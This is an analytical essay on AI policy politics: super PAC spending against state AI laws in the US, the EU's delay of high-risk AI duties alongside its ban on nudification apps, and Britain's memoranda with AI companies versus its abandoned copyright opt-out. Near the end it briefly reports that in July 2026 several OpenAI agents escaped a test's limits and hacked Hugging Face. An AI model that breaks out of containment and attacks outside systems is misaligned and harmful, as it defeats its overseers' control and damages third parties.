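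Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 on advertisements that praised or attacked candidates and seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. Many of Leading the Future's advertisements in the 2026 primaries did not mention AI either. This makes sense if most voters distrust the AI industry but are not thinking about it. An advertisement about immigration can defeat a candidate who supports AI regulation without reminding voters that AI is an issue, while politicians still know who paid for it and why.

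Bores became the group's main target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. One advertisement attacked his past work at Palantir because the company supplies software for immigration enforcement, even though a Palantir co-founder helps fund the group. Bores lost the Democratic primary. A commenter on an essay by Charbel on the forum LessWrong put the margin at about four points and said people had expected him to lose by 10 or 15. The commenter thought the industry had attacked Bores so openly that it helped him.

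This is weak evidence that the money backfired. The commenter did not say where the earlier expectations came from, and a candidate can do better than expected for many reasons. Bores also lost, as the industry wanted. The campaign probably made him and the RAISE Act better known, but legislators in other states might still conclude that writing an AI law would hurt their careers.

Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, argues more broadly that the spending is failing. The argument is based on a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns against the AI industry's influence. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, and a quarter said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong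 stand against AI companies and data centres.

People tend to overstate how much a single fact would change their vote, especially when they have just read that fact in the question. Super PACs also can't legally donate to candidates, so the survey question described a situation voters will not encounter. Voters instead see an advertisement from a group with a bland name. To find out whether the money backfires, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without it, or test whether telling voters who paid for an advertisement changes their choice.

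The money has so far failed to secure the industry's larger aim, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. It has also attracted some attention. A large public pledge may frighten politicians, but it also attracts reporters. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on AI safety, told Woolf that the new super PACs suggested AI was becoming a campaign issue.

### What the coalition has passed

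The moratorium is a fairly clear case of public attention changing the terms. The companies had said what they wanted in comments to the White House and in lobbying, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the ban the top priority of firms such as Microsoft and Meta. Opposition grew between the House and Senate votes, and the Senate removed the ban. But the vote only left state law as it was, and preemption was back in Congress less than five months later.

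Opponents of a clause can vote against it for different reasons, but people have to agree on a law's content to pass it. Paxton wants Texas to regulate lightly and protect children. Bannon wants to restrain the technology companies, and Democrats such as Senator Ed Markey want much stronger consumer protection. In Congress, the closest thing to a shared success is the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against non-consensual sexual deepfakes. It passed before the moratorium vote, with Melania Trump's support, so the coalition can't take credit for it.

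The fight may even have prevented the coalition from passing some laws. IAPP reported that Blackburn's reversal annoyed the leaders of the commerce committees in both chambers. It thought two bills she cared about, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act on digital imitations of people, had become much less likely to move forward.

States have done more. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law after the Senate vote, and the moratorium would have made either largely useless. Both laws are binding and address frontier safety directly, but they are modest. SB 53 lets the state enforce safety commitments that the company itself writes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that those that mirrored industry practice had become law, while the strictest had failed. In 2024, for instance, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required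 developers to be able to shut their models down.

Public attention thus helped keep these laws in force but did not make them strong. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have overridden both, but unlike the ten-year ban, it offered federal rules in return. By early December, Congress had not passed it or any other general override of state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could agree on a federal standard. Congress would then have to decide again which state laws to leave in place.

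## The European Union's delay of AI rules and its ban on nudification apps

Unlike the US Congress, the European Union has already passed a general law on AI. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with parts taking effect in different years. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The omnibus postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems by 12 to 16 months, as technology companies had asked. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, following a scandal over the chatbot Grok. Because the same legislators passed both measures in a single text, they are easier to compare than laws from different countries or years.

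### What the postponed duties require

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for. One group of high-risk systems helps organisations make decisions about people. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, evaluating exams and assessing loan applications. Police forces, border guards and courts use such systems too. The other group is AI that a product's safety depends on, such as software in a medical device.

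Suppliers of these systems must manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and show that a system meets the requirements before they put it on the market. They must also keep monitoring it afterwards. Some organisations that use the systems must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the problems that these duties address, including bias, poor accuracy, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack.

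Many of the people these rules protect have little say in how an organisation judges them. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch warned that someone could be denied a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. A person who does not know that anything went wrong is unlikely to complain to a journalist or a politician.

The duties for decision-making systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for products move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Some systems can stay exempt after these dates, because a supplier that has sold even one unit before the deadline can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the duties, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. A company could therefore launch a loan-scoring system in November 2027 and avoid the rules until it significantly changes the design. How long such exemptions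 last depends on which software updates regulators treat as significant.

### How the delay came about

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. It said national governments had been slow to prepare and companies needed time to adapt. Under its proposal, the duties would have started on the two new dates, or earlier if the Commission judged that enough standards and guidance were available. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this condition and fixed the dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

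The case for the delay rests largely on technical standards. The Act sets broad requirements, and European standards bodies turn them into concrete steps. If a company follows an official standard, the law presumes that it complies. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include the big American technology companies, makes this argument in *AI omnibus* (2026). It expected only a few standards by mid-2026 and several others not until late 2026 or 2027. It said that once a standard is available, companies usually need at least a year to build it into their products.

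Many governments had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents the independent bodies that certify some of the systems, pointed out that nobody could approve those bodies until the authorities were in place.

The critics didn't really dispute these facts, and they justify a delay of about this length. A standard published at the end of 2026 would give companies roughly a year before December 2027. But the standards are voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply, though probably at greater cost and legal risk. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, started on time in August 2025 with a code of practice in place of standards. The EU could have tried something similar for the simpler high-risk duties, such as documentation. People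 who apply for jobs and loans will now wait longer for protection, partly because their own governments missed a deadline.

Consumer and digital rights groups objected at once. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Simon, of the campaign group Liberties, argued that it would delay essential safeguards and give the companies what they had lobbied for. Many members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from the left and centre also opposed it. The lawyer Francine Cunningham noted that the Commission had bypassed the usual impact assessments and consultations.

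The delay was public, and Euronews reported most of these objections on the day of the proposal. But the objections came mostly from specialists, and there is little sign that politicians feared losing votes over the delay, so in Culpepper's terms it was still quiet politics.

### The charge of capture

Regulatory capture means that officials consistently adopt the policies preferred by the companies they regulate. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with companies' lobbying papers. CCIA, a lobby group for companies such as Amazon, Apple and Google, had asked for a delay until at least 12 months after standards or guidance became available. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for almost the same delay, and Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. The two campaign groups also report that the digital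 industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025.

The proposals match the requests, but that doesn't show why the Commission agreed. Officials worried about the missing standards might have chosen the same delay without any lobbying. The comparison also focuses on requests the Commission granted. CCIA, for instance, complained that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold above which a model counts as a "systemic risk". Following several requests through to the final law gives a fairer picture.

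| Subject | What DIGITALEUROPE wanted | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | December 2027 and August 2028 | Those dates or earlier | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Registration of systems that suppliers judge not to be high-risk | None | None | Kept, but simplified |
| Extra time for existing systems to mark AI-generated content | 12 months | Six months | Four months |
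| AI in machinery | Regulate it through machinery law | No such change | Moved to machinery law |

Registration matters because a supplier can avoid the high-risk duties by deciding for itself that its system poses no significant risk. The register lets outsiders see which suppliers have done this. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now called the plan to drop registration "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act", and legislators kept the requirement. Specialist critics may therefore have helped save it without much help from the public.

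The industry won the change on machinery, although the Commission had not proposed it. Negotiators had expected a final deal in late April, but disagreements over the product rules delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission must still write comparable safety requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The companies got their main demand, but Parliament and the Council did not adopt their list wholesale.

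Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, a study presented at a conference in June 2026, map the industry's influence more systematically. They list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicting roles, such as officials who move to companies they used to oversee
- market influence, such as a dominant firm setting standards for everyone
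- evasion of the law, such as ignoring or misreading existing rules
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks

The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had built and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. They counted 249 instances, most often of influence over public debate and evasion of the law. The most common justification for weaker oversight, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%.

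The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. Much quiet lobbying never reaches the news, so news reports are also a poor way to detect it. The coding also involved a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

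The definition of capture is also a problem. One of the 27 mechanisms is a government adopting the industry's framing, which a coder can record whether or not the industry is right. An official who said the AI Act's standards were late might be counted as an example of capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how much capture occurs or show that it affects regulation. The Reuters sample ends eight months before the Commission proposed the omnibus.

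The list is still useful for deciding what to look for. To test whether companies captured the omnibus, researchers would need the Commission's internal drafts from before and after its meetings with those companies. Freedom of information requests can sometimes produce such documents, and Birhane and colleagues cite earlier research on industry influence that used them.

### The Grok scandal and the ban

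Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that they had been spreading for years and had caused repeated scandals, including one in Spain in 2023 over faked pictures of girls. EU legislators were negotiating the AI Act at the time but did not ban the apps.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, attracted far more attention. Around the start of 2026, users found that it would undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at 3 million sexually explicit images over eleven days, or about 190 a minute, as well as 20,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to Eunews.

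The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* describes the reaction. xAI first restricted the feature to paying subscribers, then blocked it for everyone in countries where such images are illegal. But the research group AI Forensics found that users could still get around the restrictions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok completely.

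On 15 January, 57 MEPs, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban nudification apps under the AI Act. The Commission was supposed to review the Act's list of banned uses every year and had missed its first deadline the previous August, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Parliament's political groups were at first divided over whether to add an explicit ban. On 11 March, the Commission confirmed in a letter to an MEP that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making such images, which made it hard to argue that a ban was unnecessary.

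Several people and groups claim credit for the ban. Greens/EFA, the green group in Parliament, says it came from the group's amendment. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the omnibus. The French and Spanish governments also pushed for the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them.

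Parliament backed the ban in March as part of its position on the omnibus, and the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, 16 weeks after the MEPs' letter, whereas the AI Act itself took 39 months. As in the scandals that Culpepper and Lee studied, people with a reform to propose used the opening that public anger had created. They were also lucky in their timing, because the omnibus was already before Parliament and had to pass by 2 August 2026 to delay the high-risk duties due to start that day. The companies' need for a delay therefore helped the ban pass quickly.

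### What the ban covers

The ban applies to AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and to those that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A supplier breaks the law if it intends its system for such uses. It also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the supplier has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this.

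The ban therefore covers general chatbots and image generators as well as specialised apps, but a supplier with good safeguards is not liable every time a user finds a way around them. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block such requests, although people can get past the blocks. Anyone who removes the safeguards from an openly available model becomes responsible for the altered version.

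The rule on intimate images excludes cartoons and pictures of people who don't exist, but the rule on child sexual abuse material also covers wholly synthetic images. The rule on intimate images also excludes partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts, so an app could usually still make a picture of a real woman in a bikini without her agreement. An organisation that uses an AI system breaks the law only if its purpose is to make the forbidden material. The AI Act does not cover people who use AI privately, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would be subject to criminal law instead.

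Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Enforcement is less certain. National authorities handle much of it, and *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 MEPs had warned the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper enforcement framework. The omnibus makes the Commission responsible for AI built into very large online platforms, which should include Grok on X. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is already asking Google, Apple and Meta how the apps reach users through their platforms. But the Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella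 bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

### Comparing the delay and the ban

| | Delay of the high-risk duties | Ban on nudification |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | People who may never learn that a faulty system rejected them | Women and children who can see the pictures |
| Remedy | Detailed duties that need standards, certifiers and authorities | A prohibition that anyone can understand |
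| Effect on large firms | Postpones the cost of complying | Little new cost for those that already block such images, more for xAI |
| Time to a deal | Five and a half months from the Commission's proposal | Under four months from the MEPs' letter |

The delay and the ban both moved very quickly by EU standards, because they shared a deadline. They differ much more in their victims and remedies. A newspaper can explain in one sentence what a nudification app does and whom it harms, but an article about the duties for high-risk AI has to begin with standards and certification.

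Governments also went ahead with the ban despite some of the problems they had cited to justify the delay. Several countries had not set up their authorities, and the Commission had not finished its guidelines, but the ban took effect less than five months after the omnibus was signed. One good reason is that blocking one kind of image is easier than proving that a hiring system is fair. Still, the contrast suggests that unfinished preparations are more likely to delay a rule when few people are demanding it.

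Public attention clearly came before the ban. The Commission's November proposal did not include a ban, and the Spanish scandal of 2023 had not led to one. The ban moved the law away from what the Commission had planned, although some governments wanted it. Other large developers mostly followed the rule already and had little reason to fight it, so the ban is weak evidence that public anger can defeat a united industry. The ban is binding and carries large fines, and the risk it reduces falls under social protection.

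Specialists paid attention to the delay but the wider public mostly did not, and the central terms, except for the register, stayed close to what the companies and the Commission wanted. The new dates are also binding, but they require the authorities to wait, which reduces social protection by leaving people exposed to biased or inaccurate systems for longer. Neither measure did much for frontier safety, and the omnibus did not postpone the separate duties on the most capable general-purpose models.

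### Whether the ban drew attention away from the delay

Some of the coverage suggests that the ban drew more attention than the delay. The headline of heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps* mentions only the ban, although Parliament was also voting to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems. The headline of the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), about the deal in May, also mentions only the ban. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) mentions both but puts the ban first.

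But headlines reflect what editors expected to interest people, and most readers would probably never have looked at an article about high-risk duties. The delay had also been public for about six weeks before the scandal without provoking a wide outcry. Some people may even have first heard of the omnibus through the Grok story. The ban's supporters did not forget about the delay either, and Greens/EFA continued to describe the Commission's changes as an attempt at deregulation.

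More plausibly, the ban made the omnibus harder to vote against. After the committee vote in March, McNamara welcomed a compromise that most of Parliament could accept, and pointed out that it included the ban (European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). An MEP who rejected the final package because of the delay would also have rejected a ban on AI-made child abuse images. In March, 569 MEPs voted for Parliament's position, 45 voted against, and 23 abstained. In the final vote in June, 423 voted for, 57 voted against, and 174 abstained (Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban*). The extra abstentions could have come from MEPs who disliked the rest of the deal but didn't want to oppose the ban, or they could have had other causes, such as the change on machinery.

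In February, DIGITALEUROPE had asked for a separate law containing only the delay, because it wanted more time to argue for further changes to the Act. If the Commission had agreed, Parliament's vote would have shown how much support the delay had without the ban.

Researchers could still look for signs of distraction in the news coverage. On the day in November 2025 when the Commission proposed the high-risk delay, it also proposed weakening parts of the EU's data protection law in a separate bill. That bill also drew heavy criticism but was not linked to a scandal like Grok's. If reports about the delay became rarer after January while reports about data protection did not, that would suggest distraction. An experiment could show people a headline about the ban, the delay or both, and later ask them what the law did. To find out how the ban affected the votes, researchers would have to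 interview the MEPs who abstained and ask campaigners whether they had moved staff from work on the delay to work on the ban.

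## Britain's agreements with AI companies and its dispute over copyright

On 13 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. His department was also consulting the public on a plan to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. The agreement with Anthropic, and similar ones with OpenAI and Google later that year, caused little argument. Famous musicians protested against the copyright plan, the House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government over it, and by March 2026 the government no longer backed it. The same department handled both matters, and OpenAI and Google had a stake in both, so differences between countries or governing parties can't explain why the copyright plan caused so much more argument.

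### What the memoranda contain

Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding, in which two parties set out what they intend to do together, usually without legal force. The UK government published all three online: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). All three mention the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the dangers of advanced models.

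| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore AI tools that help people use government services online | Look for uses across government, perhaps including justice, defence and education | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and try to build a version of Gemini around England's national curriculum |
| Safety research | Continue joint research with AISI | Perhaps start a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI | Give AISI priority access to its most capable models and do joint research |
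| Science and infrastructure | Explore scientific uses and a secure supply chain for AI | Perhaps take part in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | Give British scientists priority access to its AI research tools |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

OpenAI's memorandum is the vaguest, and mostly lists things that the partnership "may" include. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made firmer promises, including "priority technical access", but the text does not specify which models AISI will receive, whether it will get them before release, or what happens if it finds something dangerous.

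All three documents are voluntary and "not legally binding". They don't oblige the government to buy anything, and Google's document states that signing will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for public contracts. The documents don't transfer public data to the companies either. Google and the department agreed to identify datasets worth preparing for scientific AI, for example on fusion energy, but they would need a separate agreement before processing any personal data.

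Parliament did not vote on the memoranda, and the press covered them mostly as business or technology news. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government focused on science* (Kahn, 2025) presented the Google agreement as a story about research and clean energy. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* was more sceptical. It noted that the government could still buy Claude instead, but suggested that OpenAI might hope for favourable policies from regulators who had come to depend on its tools. According to DESIblitz (2025), critics had called an earlier partnership with Google, from July 2025, "dangerously naive" for much the same reason.

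### Contracts that few people noticed

The memorandum with Anthropic led to a product. The technology department chose the company to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government website, which will start by helping people find work and training. Anthropic describes the assistant as one of the first major outcomes of its work with the department since signing. This doesn't show that Anthropic won the work unfairly, but a company that works closely with officials for months can learn more about what they want than a rival without a memorandum.

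Public bodies have also bought a lot of AI without competition. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) counts more than 280 such contracts since Labour came to power in 2024, using data from the procurement firm Sell to State. Many went to American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. About 60% of the contracts were below the value at which the law requires a tender. More than a third were direct awards or had no published call for bids, including the Ministry of Defence's £12 million contract with the start-up Adarga for a military AI platform.

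The total of more than £500 million from Good Law Project, a campaign group, is a rough measure of spending on AI. It includes some money for other purposes, since the largest contract pays the consultancies KPMG and Ernst & Young to train civil servants in leadership and management as well as AI. It also leaves out purchases under long-term agreements with approved suppliers and any contract whose description does not mention AI, so it misses a £240 million contract between the Ministry of Defence and Palantir.

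Members of Parliament can ask about these purchases but don't always learn much. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions what discussions it had held with three government technology and security bodies about buying AI. In *Department for Work and Pensions* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026), the department replied that it follows the government's guidelines and checks its suppliers' security, but did not mention any discussions. An evasive answer about procurement procedure is probably less likely to make the news than one about welfare payments.

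Some people objected to the government's growing use of AI. When it introduced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, one critic argued that ministers cannot effectively regulate companies while "baking them into" the government's own work, according to News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance*. The Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti recalled the Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful conviction of people who ran post offices. Horizon became a major public issue only once it had identifiable victims, years after the Post Office introduced the software.

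### The case for voluntary agreements

The government has good reason to want these memoranda, even if they are vague, because AISI depends on developers for access to unreleased models and for technical details that outsiders can't see. Google's agreement gives the institute access to its "proprietary models, data and ideas" and provides for joint publications, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a separate memorandum between Google DeepMind and AISI on basic research in safety and security.

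A company will probably share more with researchers who cannot fine it. Voluntary agreements are also quick to write and easy to change as the models improve. The United States also relies on voluntary arrangements for testing models before release. If ministers had insisted on a binding contract in 2025, they might have spent a year negotiating it while AISI had less to test.

But AISI has no legal right to the access, and a company could withdraw it when a finding is embarrassing or a launch is urgent. The American government could also forbid Google from keeping its promise to AISI, even if Google wanted to keep it. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that on 7 July 2026 the House of Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, citing American restrictions on the newest models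 from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Britain has other reasons not to upset American technology companies. In its memorandum, Google DeepMind promised to support the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal agreement between the two governments. Companies including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside that deal. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reports that talks on the deal restarted in February 2026, but the two sides still disagreed over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. The companies thus have considerable structural power in Britain, as technology firms do in Ireland.

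Ministers have tried to reduce this dependence. In August, HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced funding for domestic start-ups. In December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies. Domestic suppliers may help with public services, but they don't give AISI access to the most capable American models.

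### The plan to let AI companies use copyrighted work

In Britain, anyone who copies a copyrighted work needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. AI developers copy works when they download them and prepare them for training. The law has an exception for data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed to allow data mining for any purpose, including commercial AI training, if the developer had lawful access to the work. Owners would have to opt out with a signal that software can read, such as an instruction in the file that tells web crawlers which pages they may collect.

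This is difficult because a songwriter's work may appear on hundreds of websites, and the songwriter controls perhaps one. Individual artists would also have less time and technical help than a record company. Many feared that AI companies would take their work for free and then sell products that compete with it.

AI developers also had complaints about the plan, which the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises. Several companies that build large models preferred an exception with no opt-out, because they thought that if opting out were easy, so many copyright owners would do it that the exception would be of little use. OpenAI worried that it would have to check for new opt-outs before every training run. Google supported a modified version, but overall the plan had few enthusiastic supporters, even in the industry that ministers wanted to attract.

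The consultation closed in February 2025 with 11,520 responses. By the government's final count, 81% wanted the law to require licences in all cases, 10% wanted no change, and 3% supported the opt-out plan. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress under Section 137* (2025) had earlier put support for licences at 88%. That figure was higher because it covered only people who had replied through the online form.

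These figures do not measure British public opinion, because the respondents chose to take part and most came from the creative industries. More than 3,000 responses used campaigners' templates, but these do not account for the result. Even if a third of all responses came from templates and all of those supported licences, more than 70% of the others did too. Officials read every response without AI, using a team of about 80 people.

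### The campaign and the House of Lords

Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the plan's best-known critics, according to *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), published by ALCS, a society that collects royalties for authors. Musicians also released an album of twelve nearly silent tracks, recorded in empty studios and performance spaces. The track titles together read "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies". News reports credited the idea to Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from the developer Stability AI over its views on copyright, according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025). Because Newton-Rex supports generative AI, the government couldn't easily dismiss the protest as hostility to the technology.

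The campaigners could also press their case through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data but was going through Parliament at the time. The House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government by voting for amendments on copyright, and the House of Commons repeatedly rejected them. The two houses must normally agree on the same text, so the bill kept going back and forth, which British politicians call ping-pong. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) attributes the long exchange to the backlash among creative workers.

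Members of the Lords don't stand for election, so fear of losing votes cannot explain why they rebelled. Most ministers sit in the Commons and do face voters, but there is little evidence that they expected many people to change their vote over copyright. The rebellion instead took up the government's time and brought it bad publicity. Each defeat gave reporters a new story and made ministers explain again why they would not give way.

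In a modest final compromise, the government promised to publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright by 18 March 2026. The Act placed these duties on ministers and none on AI companies, so the companies still did not have to reveal which works they had used. But the deadline meant that the government had to address the subject again in public.

### What the government gave up

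On the day of the deadline, Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, told Parliament that the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The report's reasons included opposition to the opt-out and a lack of evidence that the change would bring much AI investment to Britain, since developers also consider cheap power, computing equipment and other laws when choosing training sites.

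This second reason was unrelated to public anger, and a careful government might have dropped the plan because of it. But ministers had chosen the opt-out as their preferred option before they had this evidence. The campaign delayed a decision and led to the Act's requirement for a fuller economic assessment, so it probably helped show that the plan was weak as well as unpopular.

The victory protects artists' incomes less than it may appear to, because copyright applies where someone makes the copy, and large AI companies told officials that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court ruled against the photo agency because the model, although trained on protected images, did not contain copies of them. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright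 questions*). Unless the courts or Parliament change this, a developer can often train abroad on British work and sell the model in Britain.

Despite the publicity around the dispute, the government decided for now not to apply British copyright rules to models trained abroad. It feared that some developers would delay their products or leave the British market, which would hurt the many businesses that build on their models. British copyright law matters more for companies that adapt models in Britain using specialist material, because they are less able to move the work abroad.

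Artists have had less success in winning new protections than in blocking a proposal, a pattern also seen with the American moratorium. In March the government promised to consult in the summer of 2026 on digital replicas, AI imitations of someone's face or voice. It had not done so by 13 October, when Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) when the consultation would start and which minister was now responsible. A petition to make AI companies disclose their training data had 10,463 of the 100,000 signatures needed for Parliament to consider a debate, according to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*. At the end of November, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors asked for a legal right to object to unauthorised replicas, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica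 rights* (2026).

### Why one issue was so much noisier

The copyright plan threatened people who knew they were affected and already had unions, publishers and royalty societies to represent them. A novelist, for example, could picture an AI company using one of their books without paying. The memorandum with OpenAI had no obvious losers. It may harm taxpayers, if the government overpays, as well as rival suppliers and people whom a faulty system later misjudges, but few of them could have known that in 2025.

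Celebrities and the interests of the press both helped draw attention to the copyright dispute. Newspapers own a lot of copyrighted work, and the *Financial Times* and the News Media Association both argued for licensing in the consultation. Readers would probably have heard about Elton John's involvement anyway, but editors had a commercial reason to stay interested in a technical dispute. No newspaper had a comparable interest in AISI's access to Google's models.

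The government's procedure also mattered. It asked the public a direct question about copyright and then needed Parliament to pass a bill, but it only had to sign the memoranda and announce them. Opponents of the memoranda had no consultation to answer and no bill to amend, and they could not easily object to a promise to "explore" something.

The comparison is imperfect because the copyright plan would have changed people's legal rights, so it deserved more scrutiny than a non-binding memorandum. The creative industries are also a powerful business lobby and might have won some concessions in private. But they had been unable to stop the government from announcing the opt-out as its preferred option, and the government retreated only after they had made the dispute public.

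| Question | Copyright plan | Memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Did attention come before a change in terms? | Yes | There was little attention, and no sign that it changed the published terms |
| Did the terms move away from what the company and government wanted? | They moved away from the government's plan, which had divided AI companies | No |
| Is the result binding? | Owners can still enforce existing copyright law, but the government could revive the opt-out | No |
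| Which risk does it reduce? | Loss of income and control over creative work | Possibly severe harm from advanced models, through AISI's research |

### Frontier safety and the lack of a vote

The copyright campaign did nothing directly for frontier safety. A strict duty to disclose training data might have helped a little, for example by letting researchers check whether a model had learned from dangerous biological research. But artists wanted disclosure so they could find their own work and charge for it, and a list made for this purpose might not be detailed enough for safety researchers. In any case, the government has so far offered only to develop "best practice" with the industry.

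AISI's access to models is more relevant to severe risks, and it came from an agreement that hardly anyone argued about. Public pressure might make that access more reliable by turning it into a legal duty, but it could also make companies more cautious about what they share.

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. After this serious incident, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether developers had to report such incidents. She also called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while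 continuing to chair ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research.

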